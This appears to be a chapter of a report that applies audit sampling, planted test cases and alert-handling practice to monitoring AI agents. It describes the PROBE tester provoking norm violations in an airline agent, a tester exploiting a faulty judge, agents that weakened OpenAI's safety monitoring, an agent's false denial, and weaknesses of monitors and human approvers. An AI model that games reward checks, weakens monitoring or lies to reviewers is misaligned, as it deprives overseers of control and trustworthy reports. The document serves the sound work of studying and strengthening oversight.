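Testing every transaction removes the risk of an unlucky sample, but an incomplete set of tests can still miss violations. The approach works for violations that a program can recognise, but a false invoice with the right tax and two approvals passes every test. In *Full Population Testing*, Freiman, Kim and Vasarhelyi (2022) applied whole-population tests to a company's general ledger, the master record of its accounts. They write that the approach shows precisely how much of the ledger is free of errors "with respect to the auditors' tests". An auditor who forgets that qualification will overestimate how much of the ledger is correct.

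Checking everything also produces more exceptions than people can read, so auditors still have to choose which to investigate. *Multidimensional audit data selection (MADS)* (No, Lee and colleagues, 2019) sets out a procedure for this. Dauksas and No (2016) presented an earlier version at a symposium, as a series of filters. Auditors first use general statistical techniques to pick unusual items out of the whole population. If there are too many, they apply indicators specific to the data, such as the type of transaction or errors they have seen before. They then rank what remains by a suspicion score and usually investigate only the top part. The filters might reduce a ledger of 1,000,000 entries to 20,000 and then to 2,000, of which the auditors read the 200 most suspicious.

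That leaves 998,000 discarded entries. According to IMA's *AICPA seeks to develop standards for use of data analytics in auditing* (2016), one purpose of the project was to justify testing such entries less closely. The 2016 version therefore includes a check in which auditors sample the discarded entries, rank the sample by suspicion, and test the highest-ranked ones. If the remaining risk is low enough, they can leave the rest untested.

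This check is weaker than it should be because it is optional and because the ranking relies on the auditors' idea of what is suspicious, which the check is supposed to test. Suppose they draw 3,000 discarded entries at random but read only the 100 most suspicious. A fraud that looks ordinary, the kind the filters were most likely to miss, will probably be among the 2,900 they skip. They would learn more by reading 100 of the 3,000 chosen at random.

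### What the ledger tests found

Filtered selection finds more problems for the same effort. Huang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Effectiveness and Efficiency of Full Population Testing versus Traditional Sampling*, compared the two methods on purchase data and found full population testing more effective and more efficient. In a dissertation on ledger auditing, *Essays toward the development, implementation, testing, and automation*, Freiman (2020) applied filters to manual entries at a multinational bank and found irregularities, including one instance of fraud. At a manufacturer, Freiman ranked the ledger entries by risk and selected the riskiest, keeping the sample about as large as in a traditional audit.

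Svanberg and colleagues reject random sampling of exceptions for the same reason. A random sample contains no higher proportion of real errors than the full set of exceptions, so it wastes auditors' time. They are right about choosing which exceptions to follow up. But an auditor who wants to know how many errors the filters missed needs a representative sample, not one drawn from the riskiest entries.

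A test on a real ledger suggests that auditors' filters miss some risks. In *Outlier Detection in Auditing*, Wei, Cho and colleagues analyzed 521,283 entries from one company's 2019 accounts. The audit team's weighted filters had marked 79 records as high-risk. The researchers then ran outlier detection, which finds items unlike the rest without predefined criteria, on six categories in which the filters had rated most records low-risk. The auditors reviewed the results and reassessed the risk.

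| What the method flagged | Items examined | Items whose risk rating rose |
|---|---|---|
| Single records | 41 | 0 |
| Whole accounts with extreme balances | 50 | 5 |
| Rare combinations, such as a user and an account | 43 | 29 |

The row for combinations is the interesting one, because each part of a combination can be common, so a filter on single fields would pass it. However, a higher rating doesn't mean an item was an error, and Wei and colleagues don't report how many of the 34 items turned out to be misstatements. The zero for single records is also ambiguous, because the auditors could not see why the method had picked those records and may have relied on the knowledge already built into their filters.

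### Putting a limit on the misses

Fulcer, Gu and colleagues, in *Application of Outlier Detection Methods in Audit Analytics*, consider it impractical to count the risky items a method wrongly labels normal, because nobody can examine every item labeled normal in a large file. An exact count is impractical for that reason, but a random sample of those items is enough to set an upper limit on how many risky ones the method missed.

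Suppose agents take 1,000,000 actions. A monitor flags 2,000, of which 90 are real violations, and leaves 998,000 unflagged. Reviewers draw 3,000 of the unflagged actions at random, read all of them and find no violations. The earlier formula, solved for *p*, gives the highest rate that would still produce a clean sample 5% of the time:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/3,000) ≈ 0.0998%.

Multiplied by 998,000, this comes to about 1,000 violations, so the reviewers can be 95% confident that the monitor missed no more than that. This is a disappointing result for 250 hours of reading in which they found no violations. The monitor caught 90 violations and may have missed anywhere from none to 1,000, so its recall could be anything from 8% to 100%. To show that recall is at least 50%, the reviewers would need to read about 33,000 actions without finding a violation, which would take some 2,800 hours.

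Finding a violation in the sample is more informative than finding none. One violation in a sample of 3,000 gives a best estimate of 333 misses and an upper limit of about 1,600. It also gives the developer an example of what the monitor overlooks.

The calculation assumes that reviewers recognise the violations they read. In the test described earlier, Anthropic's paid testers approved a clearly dangerous command 86% of the time. If reviewers noticed only 14% of violations, they could read 3,000 actions and find nothing, while the full set still contained as many as 7,100 violations. Having two people review the same items independently would at least show how often they disagree.

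### Just below the line

Banks face the same question when they monitor accounts for money laundering, and they focus on accounts that almost raised an alert. Suppose a rule flags customers who deposit more than $8,000 in cash in a week. In what they call below-the-line testing, compliance staff investigate a sample of customers who deposited between $6,000 and $8,000, as if the rule had flagged them. If 15 customers out of 200 look suspicious, the threshold is probably too high. If none do, the share of suspicious customers in that band is likely to be under 1.5%.

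This is an efficient way to set a threshold but a poor way to find out what the rule misses altogether. A launderer who uses false invoices and deposits no cash falls far below the threshold. An agent monitor has the same problem when it gives a low score to a violation it doesn't recognize.

A developer can sample both regions at different rates. Suppose 8,000 of the 998,000 unflagged actions scored just below the threshold, and reviewers read 1,000 of these and 2,000 of the other 990,000. If they find five violations near the threshold, the estimate for that band is 40, because each action read there represents eight. That may justify a lower threshold. If they find none in the other group, up to about 1,500 violations could still remain there. That upper limit is half again as high as it would be if reviewers had spent all 3,000 readings on the lower-scoring group, so a developer who worries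 most about unfamiliar misconduct should move fewer readings towards the threshold.

### Dummy transactions in a live system

Planted violations provide test cases when real violations are scarce. In an integrated test facility, auditors create a fictitious supplier, employee or department in the company's live system and run dummy transactions through it. They work out beforehand how the system should handle each one. For example, they might submit a $12,000 invoice from the fictitious supplier with only one approval, which the system should hold, and then submit the same invoice twice, which it should flag as a duplicate.

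Auditors can also test a copy of the program, but the copy may lack recent updates or changes to settings. Dummy transactions in the live system test the program that pays the bills. They also let auditors follow an exception to its end and see whether anyone opens the alert. However, auditors have to keep the dummy entries out of the published accounts and make sure that no real money leaves. They also have to guard the fictitious supplier, since a dishonest employee who knew about it could use it to hide a real payment.

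Planted tests need far fewer readings than random samples. If a monitor catches all of 59 independent planted violations, we can be 95% confident, by the formula for attribute samples, that it catches at least 95% of violations like them. Random reading took 33,000 actions to establish a catch rate of even 50%.

An agent developer can plant a test in three ways. It can add a stored trajectory containing a violation to the monitor's queue. This is safe, and it tests both the monitor and its reviewers. It can put a decoy in the agent's environment, such as a file of fake passwords, and see whether the monitor notices when an agent reads it. Or it can give an agent a task that tempts it to break a norm. The last two methods also test the agent, but they need an environment where a violation would do no harm.

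### When planted cases differ from real ones

Planted tests measure only how well a monitor catches violations like the planted ones. Wei and colleagues planted errors in the ledger of a fictional university hotel, which contained 37,869 entries. Each false entry combined ordinary values in a way that real entries did not. A method that groups entries by their combinations of categories found these errors easily. In its worst result, 65 of the 100 entries it ranked highest were planted, out of a possible 100. A method that measures how isolated each entry is did much worse, although it caught some errors that the first method missed. With a different type of planted error, the second method might well have done better than the first.

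Measured recall also depends on the mix of planted cases. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of improper deletions and 20% of data leaks. If 80% of the planted cases are deletions and the rest are leaks, its measured recall is 80%. If 80% of the real violations are leaks and the rest are deletions, its actual recall is 35%. Test writers tend to plant violations they can easily imagine and produce, and the people who wrote the monitor's norms tend to cover the same kinds.

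Fulcer and colleagues tried 265 settings of eight outlier-detection methods on a company's revenue records, in which an auditor had already identified 48 obvious outliers. The best settings placed 21 of the 48 among their 100 highest-ranked records, and one method placed none. They kept the settings that agreed best with the auditor and conceded that this could reduce the chance of finding unknown problems. In a later live audit, these settings selected 40 transactions that were not obvious outliers. One had no supporting documents and broke the client's rules, which the auditors considered an important finding. The selection was therefore useful, but a developer who keeps whichever monitor scores best on known incidents could likewise reduce the chance of finding unknown ones.

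### PROBE, a trained tester for agents

Test writers would depend less on their imagination if a program could search for violations by itself. *PROBE* (Mishra, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model to search for them by playing a customer. The model tested an agent that books flights in a simulated airline system. The agent has eight tools and must follow 20 norms, such as quoting prices only in dollars, keeping internal fare codes secret and getting explicit confirmation before changing a booking.

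The tester saw only the conversation, but after each exchange a set of checks read the full trajectory, including tool calls, and computed the tester's reward. The tester received the full reward the first time the agent broke a norm in a conversation, half the second time and nothing after that. It received more for reaching new parts of the booking process and for provoking violations that had been rare so far, and it lost some for messages no real customer would write. The limit on conversation length rose from four turns to 14 during training.

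One success shows why the checks need the whole trajectory. The tester asked for a flight to a certain airport without naming the departure airport. The agent politely asked for it, so the conversation alone looked faultless, but the agent had also called the search tool with that required field empty.

The trained tester had 4 billion parameters and the agent had 30 billion. In 50 new scenarios, the tester got the agent to break 12 of the 20 norms at least once, while an untrained tester with 30 billion parameters got it to break seven. But a language model judged violations of four of the norms, and when two of the researchers labelled 208 of its verdicts by hand, it agreed with them only 39.6% of the time. On the norm about confirmation, every violation it had reported was false. One version of the tester had learned to exploit this error. During its training, reported violations of that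 norm rose from 133 to 302, and a script confirmed none of them.

Mishra and colleagues replaced the judge with scripts and scored everything again.

| Tester | Norms broken at least once, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Fixed script of test conversations | 1 |
| Untrained model, 30 billion parameters | 7 |
| The same model, given examples | 9 |
| Trained model, 4 billion parameters | 11 |
| Model playing a cooperative customer, 30 billion parameters | 12 |

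The last row shows a problem for the method. A larger model that was only trying to book flights exposed one more norm than the trained tester did, because it completed bookings and reached the norms that apply to them. The trained tester rarely got that far. More than 90% of the agent's tool calls were searches, and in one conversation the tester kept asking about a group of eight, but the agent never made the booking that would have tested the passenger limit. Several of the most serious norms went untested for this reason.

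Results were more modest in other settings. Without further training, the tester exposed violations of eight of the 20 norms in an agent built on a different model. On the customer-service benchmark τ-bench, training raised the number of norms violated from two to three out of ten, and the number of violations in 50 conversations from 13 to 29.

These figures don't measure a monitor's recall. The agent may never break some of the 20 norms, so 11 out of 20 doesn't mean that the tester missed nine faults. PROBE is better seen as a source of planted cases. It gets the agent itself to commit violations in plausible conversations, and a developer can feed those trajectories to the monitor and count how many it flags. These cases will still over-represent violations that are easy to provoke. One training variant produced 1,914 reported violations per 100 conversations, far more than any other,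 but covered no more norms than the others did.

### Dividing the reading for agents

A developer can combine these methods by running a cheap check on every run, reviewing some runs carefully, and choosing part of that review sample at random, regardless of score. Suppose agents complete 100,000 runs a week and reviewers can read 500. They might read the 350 where review should prevent the most harm, 100 drawn at random from all the runs, and 50 with planted violations. A program that the agent's team does not control should make the random draw before the monitor assigns any scores. The reviewers should not know which group a run came from, or they may skim the random ones.

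If a violation can develop over many steps, the sampling unit should be a whole run, even though a run takes much longer to read than a single action. A stronger model could read a larger random sample first, but the upper limit on missed violations would then depend on that model's recall, so people would still need to read some of the runs it passes.

Reading a hundred random runs a week reveals little at first. After a year without a violation, the 5,200 readings would put the upper limit on the violation rate at about 0.06%, or 58 runs a week. Auditors sample a year's ledger after it is finished, but a developer may replace the model behind an agent several times a year, and readings from one version don't count towards the next. It therefore makes sense to increase the random share after each change. Reading 400 random runs in the first week without finding a violation would already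 lower the limit to 0.75%.

When a reviewer finds a violation in the random share, the developer can search the stored runs for others like it and plant variations of it the following week. Over time, the planted cases will come to resemble the agents' real violations.

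## Ranking and handling alerts

With sampling, a company decides how much its reviewers read, but the number of alerts depends on what the checks flag. Early continuous auditing systems produced more alerts than auditors could investigate. Perols and Murthy (2011), in *Information Fusion in Continuous Assurance*, knew of only two projects that had reported on building a real system, and both had this problem. One was the Siemens pilot. In the other, Debreceny and colleagues put ten embedded audit modules into Microsoft Great Plains, an accounting program, and left the question of how to handle the excess alarms to future research.

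Both systems were good at finding irregularities. But a program can easily flag a thousand items, and a person has to spend time on each one, so a more sensitive check can leave auditors worse off.

### What Siemens tried

Alles and colleagues considered preventing alarm floods one of the critical tasks of the Siemens project. They arranged the alarms in a hierarchy and chose each alarm's recipients by role. They also made it easy to switch whole groups of controls on and off.

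A hierarchy groups related alarms under a single heading. Suppose a software upgrade resets 12 password settings at one site overnight. The auditor receives one alarm about password settings at that site and can open it to see the 12 changes. But a summary can hide a serious item among trivial ones. If one of the 12 changes lets anybody log in as an administrator, the summary may look the same as if all 12 were harmless. The designer can reduce this risk by giving the heading the severity of the worst item beneath it.

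Sending alerts by role means people get only the ones they can act on. In a cybersecurity example from Best and colleagues, a company's board might receive an alert only when more than 5% of employees have not passed the basic security course and their last five phishing tests, which are fake scam emails the company sends its staff. The heads of IT and human resources would track every missed course and everyone who failed the last two tests.

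When alerts go to different departments, nobody may see all the related ones together. If purchasing learns that a supplier is new and the payments office learns that its bank account has changed, neither has much reason to worry, though an auditor who saw both alerts might. The obvious recipient of an alert is also often the manager of the department that caused it, who has an incentive to dismiss it. Best and colleagues therefore think that internal audit should also receive an alert when someone violates a predetermined rule.

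Switching off a group of controls is the fastest way to reduce alerts, but it loses the most information. Perols and Murthy point out that the ignored exceptions may contain valuable information. One professional told Best and colleagues that staff can break a rule so routinely that someone switches off the alarms because there are too many. In that case, most of the alarms are correct, and the rule or the way people work needs fixing.

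A company with too many alerts to handle can pause them and keep the check running, so that the check still stores the exceptions. It can also give each pause an owner and an end date, because a pause meant for a busy week can otherwise easily last for years.

### Four levels of alarm at AT&T

Based on experience with the AT&T system, Vasarhelyi recommended four levels of alarm. The right-hand column of the table adds hypothetical equivalents for AI agents.

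| Alarm at AT&T | Whom it should reach | Possible equivalent for agents |
|---|---|---|
| Minor, about the audit system itself | Not specified | Yesterday's logs reached the monitor three hours late |
| Low-level operational | Operating managers | An agent retried a broken tool 400 times |
| Higher-level | The auditor, who then audits the exception | An agent read a password file that its task did not require |
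| High-level, a serious crisis | Auditors and top management | An agent broke into another organisation's server |

Most of these levels have a designated recipient, which makes them more useful than a severity score from 1 to 4. Setting the thresholds between levels is harder. Vasarhelyi thought most organisations probably lacked the data and experience to do this, and would gain them only by using such a system.

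The lowest alert level needs to change for agents. At AT&T, a fault in the audit workstation was mainly a nuisance, because the billing system could not attack it. Agents at OpenAI have weakened the company's safety monitoring, so missing logs may be the first sign of a serious violation. A developer could treat missing logs as a minor fault for, say, an hour, then pass the alert to an auditor if nobody has explained them. If the agent had permission to change files on the machine that sends the logs, the developer should tell the auditor immediately.

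### How a backlog grows

Suppose five reviewers can each close 40 alerts a day, or 200 in all, and the checks produce 260. The reviewers fall behind by 60 alerts a day, so after 20 working days they have 1,200 unread alerts. If they read alerts in order of arrival, a new one waits six working days. After 60 working days, the wait is 18. The company still pays for daily checks, but its delays are getting closer to those of a periodic audit. If the reviewers read the newest alerts first, they may never reach the oldest.

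Keeping up with 260 alerts a day takes 6.5 reviewers, so the company needs seven. Seven can close 280 a day, which leaves only 20 a day for the backlog, so clearing 1,200 would take another 60 working days. Fixing the imbalance in the first week takes much less work.

A reviewer who closes 40 alerts in an eight-hour day spends 12 minutes on each, on average. Control rooms in chemical plants and refineries have a similar guideline. A paper from the engineering company ABB cites EEMUA 191, a voluntary guideline on alarm management, which recommends fewer than one alarm every ten minutes in normal operation, or fewer than 48 in eight hours. The comparison is loose because an operator may only have to adjust a valve, while an auditor may have to phone a supplier and wait two days for an answer.

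According to the magazine Chemical Engineering, operators with too many alarms have to ignore some, and plant managers then have no assurance that the operators are ignoring the right ones. Audit managers with 60 unread alerts a day are probably in the same position as those plant managers, unless something ranks the alerts before people start reading.

The number of alerts can be less predictable with agents than with clerks, because a thousand copies of an agent all change their behavior at once when the developer installs a new model. If that doubles the alerts to 520 a day, the five reviewers will be 1,200 alerts behind in less than four days. The developer should therefore run the monitor on test runs of a new version before releasing it, to estimate how many alerts to expect.

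### One exception from flag to closure

Suppose a check on Tuesday night flags a $14,500 payment to a haulage company as an exception because the log shows one approval instead of two. Before a person looks at it, software can search for related exceptions. In the design that Perols and Murthy propose, one exception can belong to several objects, such as the payment, the approval control, the employee who entered the payment and the manager who approved it. The software calculates facts about each object. For the approval control, these might include the number of breaches in the past week, whether that number is rising, how far the payment exceeded the limit and whether it was made on a holiday. Here it finds seven more payments with a single approval that week, all from the same department.

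The system opens one ticket for the eight payments and assigns it to a named person. The IIA wants every plan for fixing a problem to have an owner who stays responsible until the problem is solved. The owner should not be the manager whose approval is missing.

The reviewer then gathers evidence, preferably from records that the people involved did not write. In one of the IIA's case studies, for example, a company's expense system warned employees about possible duplicate claims and held risky claims until a manager approved them. This worked only if employees described their expenses honestly and managers were willing and able to review them properly. The internal auditors obtained data from the employees' credit card issuer showing what kind of business had taken each payment. This let them spot a purchase at a shoe shop that an employee had filed as a meal.

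The auditors also searched for restricted words, and the word "hospital" flagged a $13.26 charge at a hospital in Bahrain. The charge could have been a private bill or treatment for someone who fell ill on a business trip. A reviewer has to find out which, because the flag only shows that the word matched.

In the haulage case, the delivery took place and the price was right, but the second manager was on holiday and a deputy approved the payment by email. The payment broke the rule, but nobody stole anything. If a ticket offers only "violation" and "false alarm", reviewers can't record that a rule was broken without any theft. They need a few more options, such as "breach without loss", "authorised exception", "wrong data" and "faulty check".

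The deputy corrects the exception by entering a proper approval. The reviewer also looks for the cause, because the IIA wants auditors to establish whether a control failed in its design, its execution or both. Here the design was at fault, since the payment software had no way to transfer approval rights to a deputy. Adding that feature should stop such exceptions.

The reviewer should still test the explanation on every payment in the group rather than close all eight after checking one, because a thief who knows that the department's approvals are in disorder could hide a false payment among them. A script can do most of this testing by checking whether the deputy sent an email about each payment.

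Grouping exceptions after the check is safer than adding up payments before it. Svanberg and colleagues report that Yoon and colleagues (2021) found that aggregating data can reduce the number of alarms but also make an audit less effective. A check on a department's monthly total can't flag individual payments, whereas a reviewer can still open each payment in a group of exceptions.

The IIA expects someone to track the repair, report the exception as resolved and monitor whether the repair lasts. Its guide does not require a recorded reason for dismissing an alert as harmless. This is a gap, because dismissing an alert is the easiest way for a dishonest or hurried reviewer to get rid of it. The record could be as short as a category, a link to the evidence, a name and a date, which would let a second person reopen a sample of closed alerts and check whether the evidence supports each decision.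 The guide does tell internal auditors to review the anomalies that management's monitoring has found and how management responded, and recorded reasons would make that review much easier.

Finally, the reviewer tells whoever maintains the check why the alert was closed, and the maintainer changes the check to accept approvals from authorised deputies. Without this feedback, the same false alarms will return next month. The IIA warns that new checks may flag many transactions, but expects the workload to fall as companies improve their controls and refine the checks.

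### Scores for suspicion

When there are too many alerts to read, reviewers need to know which to read first. Hussein Issa's 2013 dissertation, *Exceptional Exceptions*, developed methods for identifying and prioritizing exceptions (Rutgers Business School, *Hussein Issa*). Each rule in such a system has a weight that reflects how suspicious experts consider a breach of it. Issa proposed getting these weights from a survey of accounting practitioners (Tojiboyev, 2025, *Rule induction from exceptions and outliers for continuous auditing*).

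Svanberg and colleagues used a purchasing system to show how awkward it can be to have several limits. Weights help with that system. The weights in this table are invented.

| Rule | Weight | $75,000 of computers from a start-up | $49,999 to a supplier in the Cayman Islands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment above $50,000 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Supplier less than two years old | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| No competing bids | 3 | 0 | 3 |
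| Supplier in a tax haven | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Suspicion score | | 4 | 7 |

Each payment breaks two rules, so a simple count ranks them equally. The weighted score puts the Cayman payment first, as an experienced auditor probably would.

The weights get out of date, however, and Tojiboyev notes that regular surveys aren't feasible in a continuous audit. The ranking can also fill the top of the list with instances of one problem. If 50 payments from the same department share a high score, reviewers may spend a day on a single problem. Tojiboyev had earlier proposed choosing exceptions that differ from each other as much as possible. A simple version would be to read the highest-scoring exception from each group before a second one from any group.

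*Exception prioritization in the continuous auditing environment* (Li, Chan and Kogan, 2016) uses belief functions, which can express ignorance as well as suspicion. A belief function divides a total of 1 between "error", "correct" and "don't know". Suppose the lack of competing bids puts 0.6 on "error" and 0.4 on "don't know", while the tax haven puts 0.5 on each. The standard method of combining them leaves the question open only to the extent that both pieces of evidence do, so "don't know" gets 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 and "error" gets the remaining 0.8.

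Suppose a recent audit also cleared the supplier, which puts 0.5 on "correct" and 0.5 on "don't know". Multiplying each share of the earlier result by each share of the new evidence gives 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 for "error", 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 for "correct" and 0.1 for "don't know". The remaining 0.4 combines "error" with "correct", which contradict each other. The method drops it and divides the other values by their sum, 0.6, so the belief in an error falls from 0.8 to about 0.67.

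A weighted score can't distinguish a payment that an auditor has investigated and cleared from one about which nobody knows anything, because both may score zero. A belief function assigns most of the belief to "correct" for the first payment and all of it to "don't know" for the second. But combining evidence this way assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent. If the company skipped the bidding because the supplier is a shell company in a tax haven, the two rules partly measure the same fact, and 0.8 is too high.

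The system that Li and colleagues designed also learns from auditors' decisions. As a simplified example, suppose auditors investigate 20 payments that lacked competing bids and confirm three errors, or 15%. The system might then lower the rule's value from 0.6 to 0.51, a fifth of the way to 0.15. The combined belief for a payment that breaks both rules would fall from 0.8 to about 0.76, and other exceptions may rank above it. According to Tojiboyev, the method also used a learning program, which produced 30 new rules from errors that auditors had confirmed.

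Tojiboyev reasonably objects that learning from errors the old rules had already flagged may reveal little about the errors that the rules miss. Tojiboyev also trains the program on outliers that auditors have investigated, including ones that no rule had flagged, and uses methods whose output a person can read as a rule. The auditors then have to divide their time between rule violations and outliers. They discover no new risks if they spend it all on violations, and they neglect risky items that the rules have already caught if they spend too much of it on outliers.

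Svanberg and colleagues accept that suspicion scores are clearly better than choosing exceptions at random. They object that the rules and weights must be redeveloped for each organisation, and that repeated learning makes a score increasingly hard to interpret. An auditor who can't tell why an alert ranks first will find it hard to say what evidence would clear it.

### Seven duplicate payments

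Rozario and Issa (2020) tested a weighted ranking on possible duplicate payments by a US county. In the county project mentioned earlier, only 7 of 6,980 exceptions were real. Svanberg and colleagues report that auditors found about four-sevenths or three-quarters of the errors by following up the highest-ranked 15% of exceptions. Three-quarters of seven isn't a whole number, so that figure presumably comes from a different set of payments.

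If the four-sevenths refers to the 6,980 exceptions, the auditors found four real duplicates by reading about 1,050 exceptions. Reading the same number at random would have found one on average, and the chance of finding four or more by luck is about 1.2%. The ranking therefore appears to work, but there were too few errors to tell how well. On a similar set of payments, the share of duplicates found could plausibly be anywhere between 18% and 90%.

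Even after the ranking, the auditors had to read about 260 exceptions for each duplicate they found. At 40 a day, that is more than six days' work for one reviewer, which may be worthwhile if the typical duplicate is $50,000 but not if it is $50. The other three duplicates were among the remaining 5,900 or so exceptions.

### Approval by habit

Ranking doesn't help if reviewers stop paying attention. Perols and Murthy draw on older research about human judgement to argue for letting software combine the exceptions. Kleinmuntz (1990) found that people are generally poor at combining several pieces of information, Iselin (1988) that too much information overloads them, and Tversky and Kahneman (1974) that they rely on rules of thumb that bias their decisions. This research is relevant but indirect, since none of it concerned people who review continuous auditing alerts every day. Svanberg and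 colleagues nevertheless cite Perols and Murthy's work as confirmation that even a modest number of exceptions can exceed what auditors can analyse.

Anthropic's paid testers provide more direct evidence about agents, since 86% of them approved a clearly dangerous command. Even allowing for the artificial setting, that failure rate is far higher than a company could accept from a control that relies on human approval.

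A second approver would help less than one might expect. If two people each approve 86% of dangerous commands and make mistakes independently, both will approve 74% of them. Real approvers will probably do worse, because each may assume the other has read the request.

Habitual approval is hard to detect because approving is nearly always correct. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, someone who approves everything is right 99.9% of the time. A company can instead plant dangerous requests and count the refusals. It can also record how long people take to decide, since someone who approves a 300-line script in two seconds has not read it. The IIA's expense case had the same weakness. The control depended on managers' willingness to review claims, and nobody can tell from a signature whether a manager looked at the receipts.

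Many Claude Code users had set standing permissions, which build the same habit into the software. Each user had probably noticed that refusals were rare.

Careless decisions also harm any system that learns from them. Suppose a check raises 200 alerts, of which 100 are real, and reviewers wrongly dismiss 86 of the real ones. The records would then contain only 14 confirmed violations, giving the check a precision of 7% instead of its true 50%. A score that learns from these records would lower the check's weight, so its alerts would fall in the ranking and fewer people would read them. Before a developer lets closed alerts adjust a monitor, someone else should reread a sample of them, including dismissed ones.

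### Language models as first reviewers

The monitors at OpenAI and Anthropic preserve people's attention by having a language model review actions first, so that people are interrupted less often. Of the 10,000 actions in OpenAI's illustration, 720 needed a review, but only three led the agent to stop and ask the user.

At those rates, five reviewers who close 200 alerts a day could handle every reviewable action from agents that take about 2,800 actions a day in total. If the reviewers saw only the cases in which the agent stopped to ask, they could cover about 670,000 actions a day. These estimates are optimistic because the rates come from ordinary work inside one company, and an attack or a new model version could raise them sharply. The three questions also went to the agent's users, who know what they asked for but are eager to see the task finished, which puts them in the same position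 as the payments manager who monitors payments.

The gain depends on whether the model is right about the actions it approves, because no person looks at them. Anthropic's monitor, for example, missed 17% of a small set of real violations. Perols and Murthy anticipated this risk and suggested that their system could also give auditors the raw exceptions, so that people could look for violations the software had dismissed and judge how well it was working. A developer can similarly have people review a random sample of the actions its model has approved.

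A model can write a reason for every alert it closes at very little cost, which few human reviewers would do. The reason should cite specific log entries so that a person can check it. Without them, even a fluent explanation is only an unsupported assurance. It would also be sensible to hide the model's verdict from human reviewers for some alerts. If they agree with the model much more often when they can see its verdict, they are probably copying it.

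### When there is no employee to ask

Much of the accountants' practice transfers directly to monitoring AI agents, because it concerns the alerts and the people who read them. Named owners, tickets, alarm levels, grouping, ranking, recorded reasons and backlog calculations work the same way whether an exception comes from a payments office or an agent.

An auditor who wants to know why something happened can ask the employee and then check the answer, and an employee who lies takes a risk. An agent will also answer, but after the false denial at OpenAI, reviewers should use its answer only to decide which records to check, never as a reason to close an alert. The person who set the task is often a better source, at least on what the agent had permission to do.

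Unlike auditors, reviewers of agents can repeat the event by restoring the agent's environment to the moment before the violation and running the agent again, say 100 times. Suppose the agent breaks the norm in 60 of those runs, but in only five of another 100 after someone rewrites an ambiguous instruction. That drop would be better evidence of the cause than most employees could give about their own behaviour. The method requires the same version of the model and a faithful copy of the environment, which is difficult to make if the agent was using live websites. The agent may also behave differently if it recognises the test.

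Correcting an agent also has wider effects than warning one clerk, because a new instruction reaches every copy of the agent at once and may cause a different fault in all of them. Before releasing the change, the developer can run the revised agent on the tasks behind last month's closed alerts, including both real violations and false alarms, to check whether it avoids the violations and still finishes the legitimate work.

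## Stopping an action or correcting it afterwards

Rewriting an agent's instructions may prevent the next violation, but it does nothing about the one that raised the alert. Accountants call a control preventive if it stops an error before it takes effect, and detective if it finds the error later, so that someone can reverse it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the United States government for Congress, sets the rules on controls for federal agencies. Its *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025) emphasise putting preventive controls first, whereas continuous auditing mostly put detective controls first.

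### Three documents and one payment

The classic preventive control in purchasing is the three-way match. Suppose a company orders 100 chairs at $80 each. The purchasing department writes the order, the warehouse records what arrives, and the supplier sends an invoice. If the invoice is for $8,000 but the warehouse counted only 90 chairs, the three documents don't match and the company holds the payment. It pays when the other ten chairs arrive or the supplier corrects the invoice to $7,200.

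The match works because different people write the documents, so a thief has to falsify more than one. The invoice is the least important of these documents. GAO's *Title 7* (1995) allowed agencies to pay without an invoice if they matched the goods received with the order and prevented duplicate and early payments.

Some agent tasks have the same structure. Before an agent refunds $40 for a returned lamp, software can check that the customer asked for the refund, that the warehouse has recorded the return, and that the amount equals the original price. The agent's statement that the lamp came back is like the supplier's invoice, and the software can ignore it. An open-ended task, such as researching medical spending, has no order listing what the agent should fetch, so the software has much less to match.

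### Why auditors checked afterwards

Continuous auditing mostly ran at intervals, and at AT&T Vasarhelyi used "continuously" to mean daily. One reason for the intervals was the load on live systems, since a clerk has to wait for any check that runs before a payment. *An Analysis of the Effects of Continuous Monitoring Controls* describes a stress test of an online sales system with three kinds of check. Simple calculations added the least load, database lookups added more, and statistics computed over many records added the most. Auditors often want the statistical ones most, because these checks can show that a payment is unusual for its supplier. In the 2025 edition of its guide, *Continuous Auditing and Monitoring*, the IIA still asks auditors to make sure that their access does not slow the business's systems.

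Auditors were also reluctant to make management's decisions. In *The Predictive Audit Framework*, Kuenkaikaew and Vasarhelyi (2013) proposed a "preventive audit" that would block suspicious transactions before the company's software carried them out. They conceded that this would put auditors in an operational role and raise questions about their independence. They also listed practical obstacles, including manual processes, development costs and a shortage of reliable models. At one bank, a monitoring group used 18 filters to review the branches' transactions, but only after they had taken place.

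Delay was tolerable because accountants can usually correct the books. If a clerk records a $500 expense twice, a correcting entry cancels the duplicate, and both entries stay visible. Money that has left the company is harder to recover, but banks and honest suppliers will often return it.

The load from checks matters less for agents than it did for clerks, because a language model takes seconds to write a call and a simple check takes a fraction of a second. Checks that use a language model need more computing, but developers can run them selectively. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) report in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* that Anthropic cut the extra computing needed by one of its safety filters from 23% to about 1%. It did this by running a light check on all traffic and a heavier one only on the small share that looked risky.

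### How much an agent does before anyone responds

If someone or something acts at a steady rate, the number of actions it takes before a response is

actions = rate × delay.

Suppose a clerk enters 60 invoices in an eight-hour day, and an agent makes a tool call every five seconds, day and night.

| Delay before a response | Clerk's actions | Agent's actions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | Fewer than 1 | 60 |
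| 1 hour | 7 or 8 | 720 |
| 1 day | 60 | 17,280 |
| 1 month | 1,200 | 518,400 |

A company that accepts a one-day delay in responding to the clerk would need to respond to the agent within five minutes to limit it to the same 60 actions. With 1,000 copies of the agent, it would have 0.3 seconds. These figures are upper limits, since a task of 500 calls ends after about 42 minutes. A daily check would usually find such a task already finished.

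Running the check more often may not help much. Kuenkaikaew and Vasarhelyi divide audit delay into the time to perform a process, pass on the information, reach a decision and put it into effect. Suppose an agent makes one call every five seconds and a monitor checks its log every ten minutes, so an action waits five minutes on average. The check takes two minutes, the alert one, the reviewer's decision 20, and stopping the agent two. The total is 30 minutes, during which the agent makes 360 calls. Checking continuously would save only five minutes, while letting a program decide would save nearly 20. In March 2026, according to Srikumar and Nguyen, an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone caught it. An agent making calls at the same rate as in the example would make 1,440 in that time.

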